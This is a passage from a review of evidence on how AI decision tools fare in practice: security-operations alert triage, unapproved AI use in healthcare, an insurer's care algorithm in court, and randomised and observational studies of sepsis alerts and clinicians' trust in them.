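The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts used all or part of the companion's text in 98 tickets (91%), agreed with its verdict in 72 (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%). The last figure overstates how often analysts accepted a proposed action, because it includes 38 drafts in which the companion classified the alert as harmless and so proposed no action to delete. Analysts kept the recommendation in 36 of the other 70 drafts, or about half.

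| Companion's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts who deleted a recommendation still kept most of the draft; the median similarity between draft and report was 94.2%. They used the companion to collect facts but made the decision themselves. Similarity fell further, to a median of 67.9%, in the seven tickets that the companion classified as malicious and the analyst classified as benign. That is low, given that even a report an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50% because both texts contained the same computer names and addresses.

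### Alerts that local knowledge settles

The companion expressed uncertainty far more often than the analysts did. In 26 tickets, analysts deleted its stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Fifteen of these involved a web address typical of a Cloudflare tunnel, which lets people reach a private computer from the internet. Attackers use such tunnels to control infected machines, but students also set them up for their own projects. The analysts knew that this was ordinary on a university network, but the companion had no tool that could provide that information.

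Banstola and colleagues call this, probably rightly, a missing prior rather than a failure of reasoning. A stronger model running the same searches would have had the same gap. An analyst could fill the gap by adding a line about student tunnels to the companion's instructions, but that line, like blanket suppression of alerts, could hide a tunnel an attacker had opened.

Analysts may have been right about all 26 tickets, but nobody checked. Deleting the doubt also removes information a later investigator could use. If the analyst replaces it with the reason for closing the alert, such as the owner's confirmation that the tunnel was theirs, a colleague can check that reason.

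### Whether the screenshots drove adoption

Banstola and colleagues conclude that verifiability was the key to adoption. Use rose soon after the screenshots were introduced, and analysts included at least some of them in 95 of the next 105 reports. In follow-up messages, analysts demanded raw evidence in six tickets and asked for an explanation in one. However, the companion's reasoning was already on the screen, so they may have had less need to ask for explanations. One analyst also said that they would need to see how the companion "got to the conclusion" to trust it more.

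The comparison over time is weak because only three tickets had text-only drafts, too few to show how analysts treated them, and one of the six analysts left a week after getting access. The companion also kept changing, and use rose again after the researchers added a new report layout in July. Many of the tickets ran under instructions the analysts had written themselves. Drafts in those tickets had a median similarity of 98.2% to the final report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions, so personal preferences about layout may have mattered a great deal.

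Screenshots also saved analysts work, because the SOC's reports normally included them and an analyst given a draft without them still had to visit each source. Analysts might have welcomed the new drafts for that reason, even if they never looked closely at the screenshots. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving some analysts links to the original pages and others screenshots ready to paste. If analysts welcomed the drafts because they could check them, both groups should use the companion about equally.

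The reluctance to accept correct text is still good evidence that accuracy alone was not enough. Analysts could not tell from a written description whether a search result was real or invented. The model handled only text, so it could not have faked a screenshot.

The companion could, however, search for the wrong thing. In one ticket, a computer had contacted a harmless service that some malware also uses, and the alert linked to a page about one such malware sample as background. The companion looked up the sample and reported it as though it were on the computer. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant, so analysts have to check that evidence concerns the computer in question as well as that it is real.

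### Calibrated trust or over-reliance

High reuse of the drafts fits either description. Analysts overruled a third of the verdicts, so their trust was not blind. One analyst also caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it is a single case. By the end of the study, one of the heaviest users reported never working tickets without the companion.

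The companion's answers were not independently checked. The analysts had read its reasoning before they decided, so their agreement cannot measure its accuracy. They also chose which tickets to bring, perhaps favouring the ones they expected it to handle well. Managers had picked experienced staff because they were more likely to notice errors, and the tool's unofficial status probably made these analysts more careful. New analysts with an approved tool might check its answers less.

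*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on two sets of alerts already labelled as attacks or harmless, so their accuracy could be measured. GPT-5 was 97.1% accurate on one set but missed one of the five real attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, was 51.4% accurate on the same set and mistook more than half of the harmless alerts for attacks. These scores do not apply to the companion, which used a different model and local data. The university could get a comparable figure by having other analysts redo a sample of tickets without seeing the drafts.

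Such a check is most needed for the 38 tickets that the companion labelled benign. Analysts agreed with all 38 labels, and the study would not have revealed whether any of those tickets were real attacks.

A randomised trial at Microsoft gives reason to worry about that kind of agreement. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 reported emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and could open its written reasons. Everyone could open the evidence, including the email's text, its links and pictures of the linked pages. The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted wrong verdicts, with reasons that fitted each email's content.

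When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without it. When it wrongly labeled a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict made an error, compared with 48% of those working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Analysts could open the evidence with one click in both cases, but this did not prevent them from missing attacks.

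The study's setup may explain some of the 29-point gap. The comparison group saw the emails in random order, while analysts with the agent saw the ones it called malicious first, then a long run of supposedly harmless ones. These analysts had also been told that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so it was reasonable to spend less effort on those emails. Bono recommends that people skip them, since reviewers mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who reviewed them caught about half of the planted attacks, and would have caught none by skipping them. Microsoft sells the agent, so the unfavourable result is more credible than the recommendation.

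A verdict that an alert is harmless is also harder to support with evidence. A screenshot can confirm that an address is on a list of known attackers, but to confirm that nothing bad happened, an analyst needs to know which logs the tool searched, over what period, and what data it could not access. The same difficulty applies to a medical scan on which an AI has marked nothing. A useful draft would therefore list the searches that found nothing and the sources the tool could not reach, so that an analyst can look for gaps without repeating the whole investigation.

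### When checking costs more than it saves

A tool saves its user time only if

*g* + *v* + *rm* < *m*

Here *m* is the time the task takes by hand, *g* is the time to run the tool and read its output, *v* is the time to check the output, and *r* is the share of outputs that the user rejects and redoes from scratch. Suppose a ticket takes 12 minutes by hand, the draft takes three minutes to produce and read, and analysts reject one draft in ten. The tool then saves time only if checking takes less than 7.8 minutes. With the same model accuracy, the average ticket takes 13.2 minutes if an analyst spends nine minutes repeating the searches, and 6.2 minutes if the analyst spends two minutes looking at screenshots.

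These figures are invented, but the analyst who repeated every search was in a position much like the first. The tool's users can then either work by hand, which means not using the tool, or accept its output unchecked, which risks over-reliance.

A slow check of a tool's output can be worthwhile if it prevents a serious mistake, such as disconnecting a hospital's servers or giving a dangerous drug. In that case the tool is worth using only if it improves decisions, because it will not make them faster. For routine outputs, staff could check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them.

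## Unapproved use and use outside the intended purpose

An organisation can check a tool's output only if it knows that staff are using the tool, and what for. Unapproved use (also called "shadow AI") and off-purpose use are different problems, but people often treat them as one because the same act can involve both. A doctor who asks a personal chatbot account for a diagnosis, for example, is using a tool the hospital has not authorised to answer a question it was not built or tested to answer. These invented examples show each problem occurring without the other.

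| | Within the tool's purpose | Outside the tool's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tool | A doctor drafts a clinic note with the hospital's note-taker | A nurse asks a chatbot that the hospital licensed for writing letters to calculate a drug dose |
| Unapproved tool | A doctor drafts the same note with a free trial of another note-taker | An analyst pastes logs into a personal chatbot account and asks whether an alert is a real attack |

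Approval determines whether data may go to the supplier and who is responsible for the tool. It does not show that the output is good enough for a particular decision. Testing can show that, but even a well-tested tool may send patient records somewhere the law does not allow.

General-purpose chatbots are hard to place in one column, because their makers offer them for almost anything. In practice, whether a use is off-purpose depends on whether anyone has tested the chatbot on that task. If a SOC tested a chatbot on several hundred of its own past alerts and found its verdicts good enough, using it to sort similar alerts would no longer be off-purpose.

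Over-reliance is different from unapproved use. A physician who prescribes antibiotics solely because of an approved sepsis alert is over-relying on it, while a doctor who corrects every line of an unapproved note-taker's draft is not. Deliberate abuse, in the everyday sense, requires intent to deceive or harm, as when someone uses a chatbot to forge a record. Most staff who use unapproved tools are probably just trying to finish their work.

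### Unapproved note-takers in the NHS

In June 2025, NHS England warned health service organisations about ambient voice technology, software that records a consultation and drafts the note. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote that products which did not meet NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice" by individuals and organisations, through free trials or direct purchase, according to Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* (2025). HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports that he told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers of such products. The trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using them.

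The warning covered two situations. A GP who starts a free trial without telling the practice is using an unapproved tool, and preventing this requires better control of staff. A practice that buys the same product has approved it, but without meeting the national standards, so it needs to improve its purchasing.

Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), guidance from a committee that represents local GPs, lists requirements for cybersecurity, data protection, clinical safety and integration with NHS systems. Practices also had to complete their own clinical safety and data protection assessments. Access to suppliers that seemed to comply was uneven across the two GP record systems it names, because NHS digital teams had been slow to approve some suppliers' connections. A GP without access to one of these suppliers could wait, keep typing notes by hand or use a tool that broke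 the rules. Slow approval could plausibly have led to unapproved use, although the committee does not report how many GPs used such tools.

The 2025 warning required any product that summarised consultations to be registered as a medical device, at least in the lowest-risk class. But in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the medicines regulator decided that some products intended only to transcribe and summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Some note-taking products may therefore have broken a rule in 2025 that no longer applied to the same software a year later, though their other obligations remained.

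Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment are still medical devices, so a tool's purpose now matters more. A supplier could add a diagnostic feature to an approved note-taking tool in a routine update, and a doctor might use the feature before anyone had assessed it. NHS England therefore asks organisations to review changes in function.

The 2025 warning is good evidence that unapproved products were in use and put patients' data at risk, but not that patients were injured. The passages quoted by HSJ and Mind the Product include no example of a harmed patient or a leaked record, and no count to support "widely used".

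### How many clinicians use unapproved tools

The best-known American figures come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells AI tools for healthcare. In its survey, 40% of health workers had encountered an unauthorised AI tool at work. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that the survey reached 518 providers and administrators in December 2025, and that 17% had used such a tool, including 15% of doctors and 19% of administrators. One in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care, more than half of those who reported any use.

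The 57% in the headline appears to be the sum of the 40% and the 17%. The 17% is more useful, since "encountering" a tool could mean seeing a colleague use it once. It could still be too low, because people may not admit to breaking a rule, or too high for hospitals in general, if people interested in AI were more likely to respond.

In a Wolters Kluwer survey, 45% of providers who had used unapproved tools said their main reason was a faster workflow, and 24% said it was better functionality. These percentages probably describe only about 40 people, because providers made up half the sample and roughly 15% of them had used such a tool. The answers fit the view that workload and poor official tools drive unapproved use, but the group is too small to rank the causes. The survey did not measure what happened to patients or their data.

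### Chatbots at the top of a hazard list

In January 2026, the American patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first among the year's health technology hazards. "Misuse" mostly means use outside the intended purpose. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that ChatGPT, Claude and similar products are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for healthcare, although clinicians and patients increasingly use them for that purpose. A hospital that approves one of these products for office work could still face this hazard.

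ECRI's most specific example concerns electrosurgery, in which a surgeon cuts tissue with an electric current and an electrode on the patient's skin carries the current away. ECRI asked a chatbot whether the electrode could go over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly answered that it could. Placing the electrode there could burn a patient, but this was a test question, so nobody was burned.

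AI chatbots rank first on ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026, but this does not show that they injure more patients than the faulty medical products ranked third. *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, explains that ECRI lists the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents. ECRI also tested only general-purpose chatbots, not products designed for health such as OpenEvidence. The list is still a reason to test a chatbot before using it for clinical questions.

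### An insurer's algorithm in court

Organisations can also be accused of using AI outside its intended purpose. In November 2023, families of American patients sued UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, an algorithm that its subsidiary naviHealth used for patients who needed care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the government's health coverage for older people. According to a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the plaintiffs allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care it owed.

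UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the central allegation false. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. Optum says qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

Nobody disputes that the company authorised nH Predict, but its use of the tool is disputed. The plaintiffs allege that staff treated a care-planning estimate as a coverage decision, while on Optum's account they used the tool only for its intended purpose. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* explains that the surviving claims depend on whether the company kept a contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company could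 have broken that promise even if the algorithm was accurate.

In February 2025, the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating from January 2017, two and a half years before the tool was introduced. The documents include performance reviews and pay data for the staff who worked on the insurance claims. These records could show whether employees had a reason to follow the algorithm even when they disagreed with it.

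The judge cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The cause of the rise is not documented. Bringing in naviHealth may have changed staff, policies and incentives as well as software, and a higher denial rate does not show which denials were wrong. Some patients may have lost care they were entitled to, which would be serious harm, but the court has not yet decided whether that happened or whether the algorithm was responsible.

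The case has moved slowly. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group told the court that no witness had yet given a deposition on the facts and that neither side had submitted arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The two sides were disputing a new theory of damages, that the insurer's misstatements had inflated the rates Medicare approved. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts cannot reopen rates a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the change and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses.

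The industry critic Wendell Potter notes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that social media posts that month still claimed the algorithm had a 90% error rate. No court has established that figure.

### What security staff say on Reddit

Security analysts know the dangers of sending data to outsiders, but many use public chatbots anyway. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The posts came from 76 discussions on three Reddit forums, and 863 of the posts were from a single forum.

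Of the 373 posts that discussed adoption, 200 described active use, 123 described evaluation or curiosity and 50 described not using the models. Of the posts about active use, 103 mentioned general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and 37 mentioned products made for security. More of the posts about evaluation mentioned security products (58) than general-purpose models (28). Nath and colleagues suggest that analysts adopt chatbots on their own for small tasks they control, while managers consider the expensive products, which need procurement and wider access to data.

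Most of the active use seems fairly low-risk. Writing scripts and searches accounted for 28% of adopted uses and writing reports for 26%, compared with 18% for sorting alerts and responding to incidents. An analyst can run a script in a test environment before relying on it. But even a low-risk task can expose data. One poster described giving models logs, screenshots and timelines to help work out what had happened, which can include usernames, internal addresses and details of a weakness that an attacker could use. It is unclear from the post whether the employer had approved this.

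Thirty-one posts raised the danger of leaking data. Ten described employers' restrictions on public models, including one company that blocked them because staff kept entering company data. Staff have no clear rule to follow in an organisation like the one another poster described, where the head of security did not know what the risks were and the chief risk officer did not know how to classify them.

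The study documents worry about leaks and some careless behaviour, but it does not count unapproved users or link any leak to an attack. Independent use can be legitimate if the employer allows it. One person can also write several posts, and the researchers could not confirm that the posters worked in security. The researchers think Reddit users may know more about new tools than security staff in general.

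### AI outside the SOC's defined workflow

Crowley reports that 79% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey use AI or machine learning tools. This total combines 36% who said AI was a defined part of SOC operations and 43% who used it outside the defined workflow. The remaining 21% either said the tools were prohibited or did not know.

The 43% should not be counted as unapproved use, because the question did not cover permission. A manager may have bought a tool and encouraged analysts to try it without writing it into any procedure. Crowley describes most users as working without governance or consistent validation. That may well be true of many of them, but the responses do not establish it for most.

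Using AI outside a defined workflow still carries a risk. If an analyst consults a chatbot before closing an alert and does not record this in the ticket, a colleague who reviews the case later will not know that the reasoning came from a model. The survey did not count incidents caused by such use.

### Sensitive files and false bug reports

In January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated security warnings. CISA said that he had permission to use ChatGPT with controls in place, and that his use was short-term and limited.

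If that is right, this was not a simple case of unapproved use, because permission to use a chatbot does not necessarily cover every document on an employee's computer. The report described a disclosure to an outside company but did not show that an adversary had obtained the files. Disclosure still matters because the organisation loses control over how long the data are kept and who can see them, and the person who uploaded them may be unable to get them back.

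The curl project, which maintains a widely used open-source program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments at the end of January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them apparently written with AI. He wrote that fewer than one in twenty of the reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

The false reports caused documented harm. Curl's small team spent time disproving them, and honest researchers lost a source of income. It is less clear how to classify the senders' behaviour. People who believed a flaw invented by a chatbot were over-relying on the chatbot, while people who knew the flaw was probably false and hoped for a payment were abusing the reward programme. Maintainers often cannot tell from a report which kind of sender wrote it. Approval rules would not have helped, because the senders did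 not work for curl. Stenberg instead removed the reward, which discourages careless reports whether or not they are written with AI.

### Bans, approved alternatives and monitoring

A ban is quick to impose and makes the rule clear. It is easiest to justify when a single disclosure could do lasting damage, for example if a hospital has no lawful basis for sending patients' records to a chatbot's supplier. The usual objection is that bans hide use instead of stopping it. Fierce Healthcare suggests that a blanket ban may not be the best approach, in its introduction to an interview with the technology chief of Wolters Kluwer's health business. That business has products to sell to hospitals that decide against a ban.

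The objection is plausible, but a ban can hide some use and still reduce the total. Suppose 100 employees use a public chatbot on the hospital's network. After a ban, 70 stop and 30 switch to their own phones. The network log now shows no users, so managers may think the problem has gone, and the 30 have a reason to keep quiet about mistakes. But the ban has also cut the number of people exposing data by 70%. If only ten had stopped, the ban would have done more to hide use from managers than to protect patients. None of the surveys compared organisations with and without bans, so the actual proportions are unknown. The NHS warning that individual clinicians could be liable might deter some of them from using unapproved tools and others from admitting it.

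If most users of unapproved tools want speed or better functions, as staff report, an approved tool that offers both should attract many of them. In January 2026, NHS England opened a registry of note-taker suppliers, which listed 19 companies at launch, according to Pharmacy Business. The registry should make compliant products easier to find, but suppliers certify themselves, and each organisation remains responsible for using its product safely. No one has published counts of unapproved note-takers from before and after the registry opened, so its effect on them is unknown.

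An approved alternative also has to be good enough to compete with public chatbots. Analysts at the university SOC came to like their companion, which kept sensitive data on site, but the tools built for the multinational company's analysts ran a small model on slow hardware. Staff with tools like these may be tempted to use a public chatbot that does the job in seconds. Nath and colleagues recommend research on how to control informal use without making it less convenient.

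Monitoring can catch disclosures that a written rule fails to prevent, as the warnings at CISA show, but a warning after an upload cannot undo it. Monitoring also misses use on personal phones, and staff may resent it. A log of which tools people open is nearly useless for detecting use outside the intended purpose, because an approved chatbot leaves the same entry whether a nurse asks it to shorten a letter or calculate a dose. ECRI recommends regular audits of AI tools' performance, training and a governance committee, but its announcement gives no evidence that these measures reduce harm.

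The evidence is slightly better for approved alternatives than for bans or monitoring, mainly because approved alternatives fit the reasons people give for breaking the rules. Hospitals could test this by introducing an approved note-taker in some departments a few months before others, then comparing how much network traffic each group sends to public AI services and how much unapproved use staff report anonymously. The anonymous reports are needed because network traffic would also fall if staff moved to using those services on their personal phones.

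## What workflow fit, trust and reliance do to outcomes

An accurate model improves outcomes only if many further steps succeed. Before a sepsis alert can save a life, the model must flag a patient who has sepsis. A clinician must see the alert, believe it enough to examine the patient, and start treatment sooner than they otherwise would have. The earlier treatment must then help. Poor workflow fit usually interferes with seeing the alert or acting on it, while mistrust interferes with believing it. Over-reliant clinicians act on the model's output even when it is wrong, so its errors affect the patient's care.

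Studies measure success by adoption (whether people use a tool), time saved, decision quality (how often people reach the right diagnosis or verdict) or harm avoided (deaths, injuries or breaches prevented). A tool can do well on the first two measures without improving the others. For example, a SOC could adopt an investigation agent and close its tickets in half the time, but still miss as many attacks as before.

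### How gains shrink along the chain

Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 800 of them. Doctors are already treating half of those, which leaves 400 whom the alert could help. If staff act on half of the remaining alerts, 200 patients get earlier treatment, and if that saves one in 30, the tool prevents about seven deaths. A better model that flagged 900 patients would prevent seven or eight. Getting staff to act on three-quarters of the alerts from the old model would prevent ten. These figures are invented and leave out any harm from false alerts, but they show how improving staff response can prevent more deaths than improving the model.

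Different study designs test different parts of the chain.

| Design | What it compares | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Model output and known diagnoses | Accuracy | Nobody acts on the output |
| Responders and non-responders | Cases where staff acted on an alert and cases where they did not | Whether responses and results go together | Staff may respond to different kinds of case |
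| Before and after | Results before and after launch | The combined effect of everything that changed | The tool may get credit for other changes |
| Threshold | Cases scoring just above and just below the alert threshold | The alert's effect on borderline cases | Says little about high-scoring cases |
| Randomised access | People or wards with the tool and without it | The effect of the tool and the response built around it | Rarely shows which part worked |
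| Planted errors | Users given correct output and users given wrong output | Whether people follow wrong output | Usually uses simulated cases |

Most research on sepsis models doesn't measure what happens to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found only three that did.

### How TREWS works and why clinicians trusted it

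One of those three concerned the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed from five years of records at three hospitals. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results, notes and medical history. Clinicians asked for alerts they could verify, so the deployed version waits for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting them. The alerts come somewhat later as a result, but clinicians can then see that something is wrong with the patient.

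Each alert leads to a page in the health record. Nurses enter an assessment there, and a physician or other qualified clinician confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives. The page also holds the treatment orders and lists the measurements the model used, with stars beside the most important. Before launch at each hospital, the team set the threshold to catch 80% of past cases and ran the alerts silently while it met with staff.

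Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at one 285-bed hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. None fully understood the model behind TREWS, and some wrongly believed it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. They did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and questioning the team that built it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients used to validate the model resembled "the patients that I'm treating".

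The clinicians saw TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and made the diagnosis themselves. Several worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients and defer to the tool. All 20 preferred it to the hospital's previous sepsis alert, but that alert was easy to improve on, and one physician called it "irritating". The interviewees had used TREWS for at least six months and agreed to talk about it, so the sample probably left out some of its critics.

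Logs from five Johns Hopkins hospitals, covering April 2018 to March 2020, show that staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Clinicians who had recently evaluated another alert were 22% more likely to respond in time. This fits what the interviewees said about learning from experience, but it could also be because people who like a tool use it more. Responses fell when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

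The logs also show how many sepsis cases were not flagged or not confirmed. A definition based on the records identified 9,805 patients with sepsis. TREWS flagged 8,033 of them, and clinicians confirmed the alert for 5,388, or 55% of the 9,805. Clinicians also confirmed sepsis in about 5,000 other patients who did not meet the definition. Some of those patients may have had antibiotics they did not need, or the definition may have missed real cases.

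### The 6,877 patients

Adams and colleagues published the main study of patients' outcomes in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, it followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and analysed the 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply that roughly 14% of patients with a prompt confirmation died, compared with 18% of the others.

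Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, point out that clinicians' responses were not randomised, so other differences between the two groups could explain the gap. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes, for example, that some teams may have taken more than three hours to respond to an alert because they were small or overwhelmed, and that their patients might have done worse with or without TREWS.

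Differences between the patients could have the same effect. Suppose that responding to an alert does nothing, and that 12% of patients with obvious sepsis die, compared with 24% of those whose sepsis is hard to recognise. If obvious cases make up 80% of promptly confirmed alerts but only half of the others, the death rates will be 14.4% and 18%. That gap is slightly larger than the one Adams and colleagues found. They adjusted for patients' condition as recorded, which leaves out some of what a physician sees at the bedside.

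The logs partly support this worry. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert during evening and night shifts, or when the patient lacked key symptoms of sepsis or had a complicated acute illness. But some of the bias may work against TREWS, because patients without the key symptoms may have been less ill, and their survival would make a slow response look safer than it was.

Even if fast responses were proven to help patients, that would not show what TREWS had contributed. Prompt confirmation of an alert was associated with antibiotic orders 1.85 hours earlier, but a physician who already suspects sepsis will confirm the alert and order antibiotics at about the same time. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it cannot show what the same physicians would have done without one.

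*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with the less accurate Epic Sepsis Model and credits much of the difference to the clinicians who helped design TREWS. It also acknowledges that the two differed in training data, in what they predicted and in how much support hospitals gave them. The claim about design is plausible, but this comparison is a poor test of it because the products differ in so many other ways.

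### Before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a deep learning model from the University of California San Diego. It labels a case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alert if the patient's data look unlike anything in its training records. In two emergency departments, it sent alerts to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than physicians do. Nurses received few alerts, about 1.65 each per month, and closed only 5.9% without responding. More than half the time, they replied that they would notify a physician immediately.

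Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the COMPOSER model launched with 1,152 from the 145 days after. They reported that COMPOSER was associated with a 1.9 percentage point fall in the hospital death rate, equivalent to 22 fewer deaths in five months.

The observed death rate fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, so about nine fewer patients died than the old rate would imply. The rest of the reported effect comes from a statistical model, which used the earlier pattern of deaths to predict a rate of 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). A forecast is a reasonable way to allow for seasons and changes in the patients, but most of the 22 lives reported as saved depend on the forecast being right, and the observed rate was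 only just below its interval.

Other results were mixed. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatment (the sepsis bundle) rose from 48.3% to 53.4%. It rose in both departments, but deaths fell significantly in only one. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to call a physician, which is consistent with nurses making that promise when they suspected an infection.

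Both departments had COMPOSER at the same time, so the study had no comparison group after the launch. Boussina and colleagues knew of no other improvement project in that period, though they suggest the alerts may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. They did not measure harm to patients who got an alert but did not have sepsis.

*Digital innovation in healthcare* used records of 718,000 patients at four English NHS trusts, one of which never introduced a sepsis screening tool. A simple before-and-after comparison found lower odds of death at every trust, including the one without a tool. Once the researchers allowed for trends that had already begun, the reduction was significant at two of the three trusts that had introduced a tool.

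### Sepsis alerts in randomised trials

Randomised trials give fairly good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. The review that described the TREWS cohort also covers a trial of 598 American emergency patients with sepsis, in which an automatic flag and a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks also rose, from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

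The flag in the American trial came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed poorly when other hospitals tested its accuracy. The pharmacist may have made the difference, since the message went to someone whose job is to get drugs to patients. But the trial tested the flag and the message together, so it is only suggestive evidence that a good workflow can make up for a weak model.

Evidence about deaths is much less consistent. A very small trial, with 142 intensive care patients, found fewer deaths with a machine learning alert. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested predictive models in four children's emergency departments. The models were meant to help staff treat more children before shock began. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, reports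 that this trial found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. The review also describes a tool for predicting falls that led to more preventive care and an immediate drop in falls, but no reduction in injuries from them.

A recent trial in San Diego used a language model to check care against the sepsis bundle and give physicians feedback in near real time. It randomised the 66 attending physicians in two emergency departments, who treated 301 patients. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance with the bundle was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without it, but that intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The trial is good evidence that feedback changed what physicians did, but almost no evidence either way about survival. A simple trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%.

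The largest sepsis trial with results, SCREEN, tested a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state rather than machine learning. It ran at five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. All the wards began with silent alerts, and groups of wards switched to visible ones in a random order (a stepped-wedge design). According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 on wards with silent alerts. After adjustment for time and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

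Such a trial needs adjustment because the visible alerts come later on average. In SCREEN, more patients had COVID-19 during the period with visible alerts (11.8% compared with 5.2%), which could have hidden a real benefit. But a result that appears only after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. Patients on the wards with visible alerts were also more likely to start dialysis or catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. A hospital that measured only how promptly patients were treated would have missed those possible harms.

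None of these trials isolates the effect of trust, but SEPTIC is more informative than most. Its factorial design tests alerts to nurses and alerts to prescribers, so researchers can estimate the effect of each separately and of the two together. Veeva's listing for the trial, *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, gives 25,668 participants in four groups. Another approach is to remove a decision that staff would otherwise make. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that called a hospital's rapid response team automatically. Deaths were lower with the automatic calls, but this too was an association.

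### Coaching in Kenyan clinics

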